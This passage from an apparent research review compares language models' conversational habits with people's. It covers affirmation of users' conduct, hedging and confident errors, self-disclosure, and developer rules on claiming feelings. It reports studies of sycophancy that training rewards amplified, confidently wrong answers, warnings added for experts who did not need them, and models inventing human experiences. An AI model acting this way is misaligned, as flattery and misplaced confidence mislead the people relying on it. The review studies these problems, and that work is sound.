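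GPT-4o did the labelling. It agreed well with human annotators about clear approval and disapproval but much less well about the middle categories, so the exact shares in the last column are uncertain. However, labelling errors seem unlikely to explain such a consistent shortage of disapproval.

### The human benchmark is web text

The human advice in this study came from Reddit and advice columns, the kind of web text that models train on. If models had simply absorbed how people on the web respond to confessions, they would tell more posters that they were wrong. On this measure the models have moved away from the web's norm, so web text can't be the direct cause.

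The study also can't show that models are more affirming than people are in conversation. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole are strangers whom the poster has invited to pass judgment. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with crowd workers' verdicts, but crowd workers are strangers too. A friend hearing the rubbish story over a drink might say "Oh, everyone does that", and Pomerantz's account of self-criticism gives some reason to expect this. If so, the models would be closer to friends than to Reddit. The study didn't record friends giving advice, so the comparison that matters most for conversational norms is still missing.

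Friends can also show disapproval with a raised eyebrow, or reassure someone first and bring up the problem later. A chatbot that reassures the user but never brings up the problem follows only half of this norm.

### Effects on apologies

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

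Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, people who read the affirming reply were 21% to 28% less willing to do so than people who read the critical one. In the live chats the difference was 10%, or about half a point on the scale. In letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of the people who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

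The researchers left out a neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the affirmation and how much from the criticism. A chatbot that insists someone behaved unacceptably might well push them to apologise more than they would have on their own.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, half the replies were warm and informal, with openings such as "Hey there", and half were more machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Making a model sound much more like a friend could therefore leave its users just as sure of themselves, and it would not correct the judgments in its replies.

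### People prefer the agreeable version

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, where the researchers report a figure, were 13% more likely to want to use the source again. Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) found a similar preference in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). The 438 participants each picked a relationship issue that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its ordinary settings.

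People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, which suggests that validation is already the default. The experiment covered one topic and one conversation, and feeling that they had learned more doesn't mean people made better decisions. People might come to value a challenging chatbot after a few months.

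Users also contribute to the lack of conflict. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises experiments in which participants talked to an AI that was trying to change their minds. Compared with participants who believed it was a person, those who knew it was an AI disagreed less openly and used fewer negations and words like "but". They argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded. Many chatbot conversations may therefore lack conflict partly because users see no point in arguing. If developers train on chat logs, their training data would contain less human disagreement than conversations between people do.

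### Filtered out, suppressed or overshot?

Developers do filter some hostile text out before training, as with C4's blocklist, and a list of swear words could exclude r/AmITheAsshole because of its name alone. But the models in Kwon and colleagues' disputes readily produced angry replies, so they must have learned anger from some source, whether forums or novels. Filtering out abuse also wouldn't explain why models disapprove so much less than advice columnists, whose criticism is usually civil enough to pass a filter.

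It is also possible that the models learned the hostility and later training suppressed it. This fits the fact that they are calm by default but angry in some role-play. But suppression alone should remove the insults and leave the judgment. The Reddit reply about the rubbish would lose the word "asshole" and still tell the poster to take the bags home, whereas GPT-4o changed the verdict.

The remaining explanation, which has the most evidence, is that training rewarded agreement until models became more approving than the people they learned from. Bian and colleagues examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two large collections of rated model answers that researchers use for preference optimisation, and found that the preferred answers in both were more positive in tone. Lee also recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward.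 The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said that the new signal had weakened the one that had been holding sycophancy in check.

The OpenAI case is the closest thing here to an experiment, because the model changed soon after the reward did, though the update also contained other changes. The preference data are weaker evidence, because a positive answer may also be clearer or more helpful, and raters may have chosen it for those reasons rather than its tone.

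This doesn't rule out some filtering and suppression too. The most useful missing evidence is how base models respond to the same advice requests. Bian and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested only models that had some further training after pretraining. If a base model writing a Reddit reply disapproved about as often as Redditors do, and its tuned version almost never did, the case for overshooting would be very strong. If the base model was already too approving, the training text would be part of the cause.

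Overshooting also seems fairly easy to reduce. Lee describes simulations by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, in which eight models talked to simulated users with delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut affirmations of the delusions by 73.8%, so the models were able to push back but didn't do so by default. It is less certain whether users would choose such a chatbot, given Hall and Hart's results.

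### Could aggression shape a polite model?

Palmer and Schneier's claim is hard to test as written, but a version of it could be true. If much of the disagreement on the web is hostile, a model trained on that text might learn to associate the two so closely that when later training penalises hostility, the model also stops disagreeing. It would then be too polite to be useful. It could have learned from spoken disagreement, with its "well, yeah, but", that people often object to things and stay friends.

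To test this, researchers could train two base models on text with the same amount of disagreement, rude in one case and civil in the other, and then give both the same further training. If the model trained on rude text agreed with users more, that would support the claim. If both models agreed with users equally often, the further training would be enough to explain the agreeableness. A later section describes an experiment that varied only the amount of toxic text, which addresses a slightly different question.

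A test using existing models would take fewer resources. Researchers could estimate how likely a base model is to continue each of several thousand prompts with a hostile reply, then check whether the tuned version is most evasive on the prompts where hostility is most likely. A match would be suggestive but not conclusive, because annotators may also have been told to take extra care with touchy subjects.

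The little evidence available suggests that online aggression is not the cause of models' caution. If it were, we would expect the caution to be concentrated on topics people fight about. But models withhold criticism when people ask for ordinary advice, and Zhao and Hawkins found that they hedge their praise of good poems, a subject that rarely starts arguments online.

Hostile web text could also have shaped today's assistants indirectly, if developers saw early models produce abuse and wrote stricter rules in response. But a model trained only on gentle conversation would be just as cautious under the same rules, and better training text would not make it more willing to disagree.

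## Do models hedge like speakers, like writers or like neither?

Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedge their praise of good poems more than people do. But when models answer factual questions, they seldom hedge, even when they are wrong. The two findings are compatible because hedges have several uses, and a model can hedge too much for one purpose and too little for another.

### What people use hedges for

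Suppose somebody points at a clock tower and says, "That's medieval, isn't it?" A friend who half remembers the answer might reply, "Um, I think it's a bit later than that. Maybe 1880-something?" "I think" and "maybe" mark uncertainty about the date. "A bit later" only softens the correction, since the friend knows the tower is centuries younger. "Um" gives the friend time to remember, and "I think" may partly do the same.

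An encyclopedia entry might read, "The tower probably dates from the 1880s, although no building records survive." This expresses uncertainty and gives a reason for it, but the writer isn't correcting anyone or filling a pause. A research paper might use "the brickwork suggests" or "it is possible that". A tourist website would probably give the date as "Built in 1887", without a hedge.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several kinds of text, including news, books, Reddit comments and research papers, and found that the most frequent ones varied between them. This fits the difference between conversational and academic hedges in Biber's data. But the paper gives no figures for everyday conversation, so we can't tell from its counts how much a shortage of conversation in web text would change the mix of these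 expressions.

Plain assertion is also likely to be common on the web because people can stay silent when they don't know something. People who don't know when a tower was built seldom write a page about it, and forum users can skip a question they can't answer. In conversation, someone who is asked a question has to say something, even if it is only "No idea, sorry". Web text may therefore contain fewer examples of people answering when they are unsure than conversation does, though confirming this would require a count.

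Ulmer and colleagues also review research on why people hedge. Status affects hedging, as Brown and Levinson's theory predicts, and people also hedge more when a mistake would have serious consequences. They hedge to protect their reputation too, because listeners are less likely to blame someone who said "the deadline might be tomorrow" than someone who said "I'm sure". Hedging words are vague. Across studies, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

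### Hedges in essays and typed chat

In essays, models use ordinary hedges about as often as human writers do, but they seem to overuse a vaguer kind. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 75 by experts and 75 by non-experts. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without pointing to any evidence. One example would be stressing how complex a subject is.

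| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Essays that leave the question open | 3% | 8% | 24% |

The models were instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty, but the human authors were not. Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have increased it. A language model also did the labelling, without a systematic check against human labels, so the doubling is fairly tentative.

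Models also remove pronouns, which conversational hedges such as "I think" need. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model had 50% fewer pronouns than essays they wrote themselves. The pronoun count doesn't show how many hedges disappeared, though, or whether impersonal words such as "arguably" replaced them.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to conversation in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried, by live text chat, to talk them into particular answers, about half of them wrong. For the same amount of text, Claude used fewer hedges such as "maybe" and "in my opinion" than the human persuaders did. It also used extreme words such as "completely" more often, but milder intensifiers such as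 "deeply" less often.

Claude and the human persuaders both typed, so typing can't explain the difference. But Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, so Claude may well have used more hedges in total. Persuasion also discourages hedging, and a model may follow an instruction to persuade more strictly than a person would. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how models hedge by default.

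Neither comparison covers casual talk. Nieth and colleagues found that models' conversations were less involved than recorded ones, so models might also use fewer spoken hedges, but the study's main results don't list hedges separately. It is still unclear whether models use "sort of" as often as friends do in conversation.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

The best-known study of how models express doubt is now fairly old. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, no more than 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. (The paper's text gives 5%, but its table gives 0%.)

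The researchers then used 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to say how certain they were. On average, 20% of the answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a weakener, such as "maybe". Strengtheners were a poor guide to accuracy, since 47% of the answers with one were wrong.

Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* that showed a similar problem. Chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts, and ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses.

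In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked the models 142 factual questions, each in two versions, one complete and one missing key information. One incomplete question, "Of which tribe was this chief?", left out that the chief was Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the incomplete cases, and answered the rest.

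The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, or about 17% of all the answers they attempted. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was a weak warning of error. Someone shown one wrong answer and one right answer, each picked at random, would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time by choosing the more hedged answer and tossing a coin for ties.

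Missing information made little difference to how often the models hedged. They hedged in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, such as one that didn't specify which chief the user meant, and in 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions. This difference could be due to chance.

Some of the study's choices probably lowered its count of hedges. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. They also asked for concise answers, which left less room to express doubt. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first, but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

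Hedging also varied between models. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, hedged only 19%, so low hedging is not a fixed property of language models, or even of one company's models. Neither this study nor Zhou and colleagues' had people answer the same questions, and many people are also confident when they are wrong. The results therefore show that models give too little warning of their errors, but not that they give less than people do.

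### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

Models might hedge consistently but in their own way, for example by writing "perhaps" when they are nearly certain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to use hedges when uncertain, and then estimated each model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly:

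confidence in a sentence = 1 − (repeat answers that contradict it ÷ all repeat answers)

If 5 of 20 repeat answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.75. Averaging this score over all the sentences that contain "probably" gives the model's confidence when it uses that word.

These averages worked fairly well within one kind of task but less well when applied to others. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 on the same task to 0.26 on a different one. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so "probably" and "possibly" often meant nearly the same thing.

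Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Such a model is more reliable about when to hedge than about how strongly.

Some of this inconsistency may be human-like. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people understand the same hedge as a higher probability when the event is common, although each person tends to use a fairly consistent vocabulary. Liu and Cohan didn't test people, so it is hard to say how much less consistent the models are than people.

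### Cautious about the wrong things

Suppose an assistant answers the question about the clock tower: "It does have a medieval look, but it was built in 1887. Historical details can vary, so you may want to check with a local archive." The first few words soften the correction, much as the friend did. The caution at the end would fit an answer about any building. The exact date is the part most likely to be wrong, but it has no hedge, whereas the friend was vaguer but made it clear which part to doubt.

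A model can produce this mixture if different cues trigger its hedges. Doubt about a fact should depend on how likely the model's answer is to be right, whereas softening depends on the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues tested the effect of the situation by giving six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different scenes. In a neutral scene, most models' answers expressed no level of confidence, or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When the models were cast as a citizen answering a monarch, their answers almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

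The models hedged more in front of a monarch, although the questions were no harder. People also hedge more with their superiors, so the models have learned a real norm, but this makes the number of hedges a poor measure of the models' knowledge. The experiment also shows that models that express little about their confidence by default can express much more when the scene calls for it.

Models don't always adapt their caution to the listener. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 50 safety questions, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia. Users who said they were physicians or pharmacology researchers got no fewer warnings than anonymous users. Two chemists talking at work would probably skip some of these warnings. Warnings add to the impression that a model is careful, though they aren't strictly hedges because they don't weaken the claim.

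Serious situations may even make models less informative about risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. People hedge more when the stakes are high, but hedging and explaining probabilities are different measures, and a person might also avoid discussing percentages with a frightened friend.

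Not all models soften their answers by default. In the multiple-choice part of Zhao and Hawkins's study, most models given no goal answered roughly as they did when told to be both honest and kind, but GPT-4o given no goal ranked the options almost exactly as it did when told only to be informative.

### What readers and reward models make of doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested how readers react to hedges. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on that answer or look it up themselves. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of an open reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score answers during preference optimisation.

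| Wording | Example | Readers who relied on it | Average reward score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | "It's…" | about 90% | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | "I'm 100% certain it's…" | about 90% | 0.82 |
| Weakened | "I'm not sure, maybe it's…" | about 10% | −1.86 |

Readers treated a plain answer as a confident one, so a model that leaves out a hedge misleads them almost as much as one that claims to be certain. In a follow-up, people played 50 rounds with an AI that was overconfident in five of the first 20. In the rounds where its wording matched its accuracy, they made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people whose AI had started out underconfident. The experiment was small, with 25 people per group, but it suggests that overconfidence does more lasting harm than underconfidence.

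The reward scores would push a model strongly towards plain answers, but there is much weaker evidence that human judges dislike doubt. In the datasets behind the reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.0% of the texts that judges rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Judges may have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were wrong, since models are more likely to be mistaken when they hedge. The reward model's penalty is harder to explain by errors, although a plain answer is usually better for a question as simple as a country's capital.

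### Web text or tuning?

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-3 models at three stages of training to find out where the overconfidence begins. The base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the model with preference optimisation used more strengtheners. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same direction. If web text had taught the models to sound certain, the base models should already have preferred strengtheners.

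However, most of the prompts asked the models to express certainty or doubt. The comparison therefore shows which of the two the base models expressed, but not how often they would have hedged without being asked. Web text could still teach a model to give unhedged answers by default, and preference optimisation could strengthen that tendency. The models are also several generations old.

The text used for instruction tuning could also contribute. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets and found more strengtheners than weakeners in three of them, though in most of the datasets the majority of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous. Later training has mixed effects. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that after preference optimisation, models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy less well, but the percentages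 they stated matched it better.

The evidence that web text shapes models' hedging is stronger for which hedges they use than for how often they hedge. Ulmer and colleagues found that expressions common in their text collections also tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. But they don't know whether the models trained on those collections. Words such as "might" are also common in nearly all English, so comparing the answers with phone calls could have given a similar result. Zhou and colleagues suspect that relying on written internet text limits the range of hedges models learn. They suggest adding podcasts and conversations between peers, but they didn't test this.

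Further training can teach models pretrained on web text to hedge when they are unsure. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models to match their hedges to how much their own answers varied, and the match improved. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B also expressed its confidence more reliably in words after fine-tuning.

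I attribute the shortage of doubt mainly to preference optimisation, with moderate confidence because the key comparison is old. The preference for impersonal hedges over "I think" looks more like an effect of written registers, but a company's guidelines on tone could produce it too. None of these studies separates the two causes for hedged praise or all-purpose caution. To separate them, a study could take questions that people answered aloud in recorded conversations, put them to the base and tuned versions of a current model, and count each kind of hedge separately.

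## What do models learn about talking about oneself?

Psychologists use the term self-disclosure for telling other people personal things, such as details about one's family, one's ambitions or what one is ashamed of. A first-person remark like "I think it's a bit later than that" reveals hardly anything personal. Users confide in chatbots and also ask them personal questions. Web text could influence how a model handles either situation, but developers have also written rules about what their models may claim to be or feel.

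### How people open up

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out the classic account of self-disclosure, social penetration theory, in 1973. They described relationships as developing through disclosure that covers more topics (breadth) and becomes more private (depth). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides depth into four levels. A baker might start with a public fact ("I work at the bakery on the corner") and then mention a preference ("I like the early shifts"). Later they might say what the job means to them ("I don't know if I want to take it over from Mum"), and they might admit a fear ("I lie awake thinking I'll ruin it") only to someone they trust.

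People also tend to respond to a disclosure with one of roughly the same depth, a finding that Kwok and colleagues trace to a 1975 study by Rubin. After the remark about early shifts, we would expect the other person to mention their own working hours and would be startled if they described their divorce.

Disclosure and liking reinforce each other. Collins and Miller's review of earlier studies, *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994), found that people who disclose intimate things tend to be liked more, and that people disclose more to those they already like and like someone more after confiding in them. In *Taking turns* (2013), Sprecher, Treger and colleagues varied whether people disclosed to each other reciprocally in a first encounter, and found that reciprocal disclosure promoted liking.

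Typing doesn't necessarily make people more reserved. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, in *From Perception to Behavior*, proposed that people perceive a partner's first disclosure as more intimate in text chat than face to face, and so respond with a more intimate disclosure. If so, typing wouldn't explain why a chatbot reveals little in return.

### Confessions on the web

On a forum, the baker might go through all four levels in one post, under a made-up name: "I'm supposed to take over my mum's bakery next year and I lie awake thinking I'll ruin it. She's given thirty years to the place. Do I tell her?" Strangers would probably reply with advice or a verdict on who is being unreasonable. Some might add a story of their own, but nobody has to. The baker also can't open up gradually, because readers need most of the story before they can answer.

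Posts like this contain intimate writing without the slow exchange that normally surrounds it. A model trained on them might treat a stranger's private confession as a normal way to start a conversation and respond with a complete set of advice. This inference is based on how forums work rather than on a count of disclosures in forums and recorded talk, so it is much weaker than the evidence from the register counts.

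Nearly everyone who writes "when I was little" online had a childhood or is writing as a character who did. A base model continuing a forum post should therefore write as if it had a childhood, a body and occasional trouble sleeping, because such text usually comes next. Newer web pages also contain chatbots' statements about being an AI, so a recent base model may produce those too, but mainly where the text already looks like a conversation with a chatbot.

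### Models can write the confession

Models that have been through later training can still talk about a human life when the prompt asks them to play a person. Kwok and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B play simulated users in an experiment. One of these users writes, "my chest gets so tight before i hit send".

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro played the users in conversations with four assistants, one of which was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. Crowd workers who read 290 of the dialogues rated the simulated users an average of 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the assistants 3.47. The assistants' more limited self-presentation is therefore at least partly a default, since Gemini could sound considerably more human when playing a user.

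In these simulations, Kwok and colleagues gave the model a persona, a private vulnerability and a target depth of disclosure for each message, and let it try up to 12 times to pass an automatic check. Someone making a new friend has to judge the depth without this help, so the simulations don't show that a model would disclose at the right times on its own.

### Answering somebody else's trouble

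People do not always respond well to a disclosure. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people in the United States to support an AI partner that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a relative. Each participant had three typed conversations of about four minutes. In 78% of their 16,975 messages, participants shared the partner's feelings, showed understanding or expressed care. In the other 22%, they did things that guides to empathy advise against, including giving unsolicited advice, dismissing the partner's feelings and turning the conversation to themselves.

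Some participants received coaching between conversations, which reduced unsolicited advice, so the rate without coaching was probably higher. The participants also knew that their partner was an AI, so they may have seen less point in telling it about their own lives than in telling a friend.

Kumar and colleagues count turning the conversation to oneself as a fault, but reciprocity often calls for sharing a similar story. Which norm applies depends on the situation. Someone whose father has just died probably wants to be listened to, while someone complaining about a manager may be glad to hear "God, mine's exactly the same". A model that always avoided turning the conversation to itself would respond well to grief but sound like a counsellor in a casual chat.

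Kwok and colleagues compared eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, with the human supporters in ESConv, a collection of typed conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. They ran each model through conversations in which the user's disclosures became deeper, became shallower, or became deeper and then shallower. They then looked for stretches of the human conversations that followed a similar pattern.

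The table shows how far the models' scores were above or below the human supporters', from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The labels record whether a reply shows a behaviour, so a gap of 0.25 means that roughly 25 more replies in every hundred showed it. Of the behaviours in the table, relatability (relating to the user's experience) is the closest to offering a matching story.

| Behaviour | Disclosure deepens | Disclosure recedes | Deepens, then recedes |
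| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | +0.18 to +0.50 | +0.14 to +0.59 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Validation | +0.25 to +0.48 | +0.14 to +0.56 | +0.25 to +0.52 |
| Relatability | −0.04 to +0.46 | −0.17 to +0.22 | −0.10 to +0.38 |

Every model expressed more empathy and validation than the human supporters in all three kinds of conversation. Validation can turn into the sycophancy described earlier, but a model can acknowledge that somebody is upset without approving of what they did. Some models showed less relatability than the humans, and others showed much more. The models' extra warmth therefore comes more reliably from affirming the user than from claiming common ground.

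The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The three AI judges that labelled the replies were also among the eight models compared, and they may favour or recognise their own style. The models answered simulated users, while the human supporters answered real people with different problems. The supporters also often write very short replies, which have less room for a validating sentence.

### Letting the subject drop

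Someone who has just admitted a fear may want to talk about something ordinary next, and a considerate listener usually goes along. In one of the human conversations, a supporter called the other person's anxiety about a test valid, then asked, "What was your score?" Kwok and colleagues found that, for several behaviours, the models' pattern differed from people's more consistently when disclosure became shallower than when it became deeper.

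One simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks during a project and then spent several turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user mentioned having to find the project's rubric, the model's advice included "If searching starts another panic attack, stop, ground yourself". In a comparison conversation where the user hadn't mentioned panic attacks, the model gave only scheduling advice.

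The researchers tested how long such effects last in four of the models by following the deep disclosures with four shallow turns. At the end of the deep part, they found 38 differences from a conversation that had been shallow throughout, counting each behaviour in each model separately. Thirty of these differences were still detectable four turns later, though the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

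Some users may find it thoughtful to be reminded of a panic attack, and remembering it isn't a mistake in itself. The study didn't measure how users felt about the reminder. But a friend could remember the attack silently, and perhaps raise it another day, whereas a chatbot's memory of the conversation shows only in what it writes.

### What models say about themselves

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how four 2024 systems (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) present themselves. They wrote 120 questions and remarks likely to bring out human-like behaviour, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight scenarios ranging from friendship to planning a trip. This produced 960 five-turn conversations with each system. AI judges looked for 13 behaviours, including claims to have a body, a personal history or feelings, and the researchers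 counted first-person pronouns separately.

Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of the messages from all four systems. But some messages claimed human experiences. When asked how it coped with uncomfortable situations, one model recommended arriving early at parties and wrote, "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths." The answer is reciprocal, but it describes an experience no language model has had.

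Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the opening turn in at least half of the conversations that contained them. A single-question test would miss many of these cases. After a reply that claimed feelings or a body, the next reply was also more likely to make similar claims. Next-token prediction could explain this, because a dialogue in which one speaker has mentioned getting nervous at parties resembles a dialogue between two people. But a user who keeps asking about feelings would produce the same pattern.

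Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the systems are similar because of shared methods of later training, which reduce references to family or childhood and encourage friendliness. Web text could also explain the similarity, since the four companies probably trained on much of the same text. But web text should encourage stories about childhood, and a person asked for a favourite childhood activity would normally just name one. If models decline to name one, later training is the more likely reason.

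The experiment included no base models, so it can't show how much post-training changed the models' behavior. Testing a base model would require giving it a neutral transcript to continue, because labelling one speaker "AI" would prompt the disclaimers, and giving both speakers human names would prompt the memories.

### Rules about feelings and human pasts

Developers set this norm deliberately. OpenAI (2025) publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from developers and users.

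In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to "pretend to be human or have feelings" but still to answer pleasantries naturally. In one example, a user who feels sad asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply about cosmic rays flipping the model's bits and getting it down, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that a language model has no feelings, because that is neither natural nor empathetic. The approved reply is "I'm chugging along as always", followed by a question about the user.

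The distinction is narrow. An approved reply to a compliment in the same document includes "it means a lot", which a reader could easily take as a statement of feeling. OpenAI's test seems to be whether a pleasantry is likely to make someone think the model is human. OpenAI also asks the assistant not to make confident claims either way about consciousness, and not to raise the subject itself.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the current rules may differ in detail from the October wording.

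*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It says Claude should never try to create "false impressions of itself", even through technically true statements or misleading hints. A made-up memory offered to comfort a user would break this honesty rule even if the user never asked whether the memory was real.

The rule covers sincere assertions, which a speaker presents as true. Anthropic distinguishes these from performative ones, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude to play a retired sailor, the sailor can reminisce about storms without Claude lying. Businesses can also give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks. Companion apps are a harder case, because a user may begin by enjoying a character's invented past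 and gradually come to believe it.

Both companies also rule out the white lies that people use to console each other. OpenAI doesn't want the assistant to tell a man who cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him. Anthropic discusses someone who asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight gives the owner a clarity they didn't have at the time. These policies intentionally depart from ordinary conversation, so training on more recordings of friends comforting each other would not bring models into line with them.

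### Reciprocity without a human past

Following these rules weakens rapport if users expect something in return when they confide in a model. The experiments summarised in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) suggest that people reciprocate with machines too. Users disclosed more after a chatbot did, although the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

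But more disclosure isn't necessarily good for the user. Friends who share secrets usually learn something private about each other, but a user who responds to a chatbot's invented secret gives away real information and gets fiction in return. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec also bars the assistant from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative, which limits how far it could reciprocate even with true statements.

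An invented past may also fail to convince people. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of a robot that worked on tasks with people, the results contradicted what the researchers expected from earlier work on disclosure. One possible reason they give is that participants didn't regard the robot's stories as genuine sharing. One participant seemed more interested in the robot's own attributes than in its supposed experiences. Another felt that its questions were superficial without real reciprocity. This suggests a more honest form of disclosure, in which a machine answers questions about how it works. But when a person confides that they are afraid of ruining the family business, a fact about the machine's memory limit is hardly an equal exchange.

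A model can also draw on other people's experience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, and the approved reply mentions that many people have their own story of an unfair grounding. Confessional web writing is probably a good source for such replies, since it contains many accounts of things people rarely admit in person. The teenager learns that others have been through the same thing, and the model doesn't have to make up an experience of its own. But a friend who described their own grounding would also be confiding in the teenager, which the model's reply does not do.

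## Does instruction tuning correct the skew?

The best-documented effect of tuning on models' language is grammatical, and it takes them further from speech. Tuned models write more densely than the base models they come from, with more nouns and more clauses built on "-ing" verbs, even when they are continuing a film script. Developers presumably didn't ask for this change, but they do write explicit rules about what a model may claim to feel, so it is less surprising that tuning also changes how models talk about themselves. Its effect on how models take part in a conversation is less clear, because few experiments on this include a base model.

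### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts and had them write the next 500. The texts were academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts, and film and television scripts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The researchers told the tuned models to match the opening's style, tone and diction, but gave the base models only the opening. All six models produced usable continuations for 8,290 texts, and the researchers compared these with what the human writers wrote next.

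In this test, a prompt with 500 words of podcast leaves little doubt about the register, so ambiguity can't explain a poor continuation. The tuned models still differed from people in many of Biber's linguistic features and in their vocabulary.

| Feature | Example | Tuned models compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
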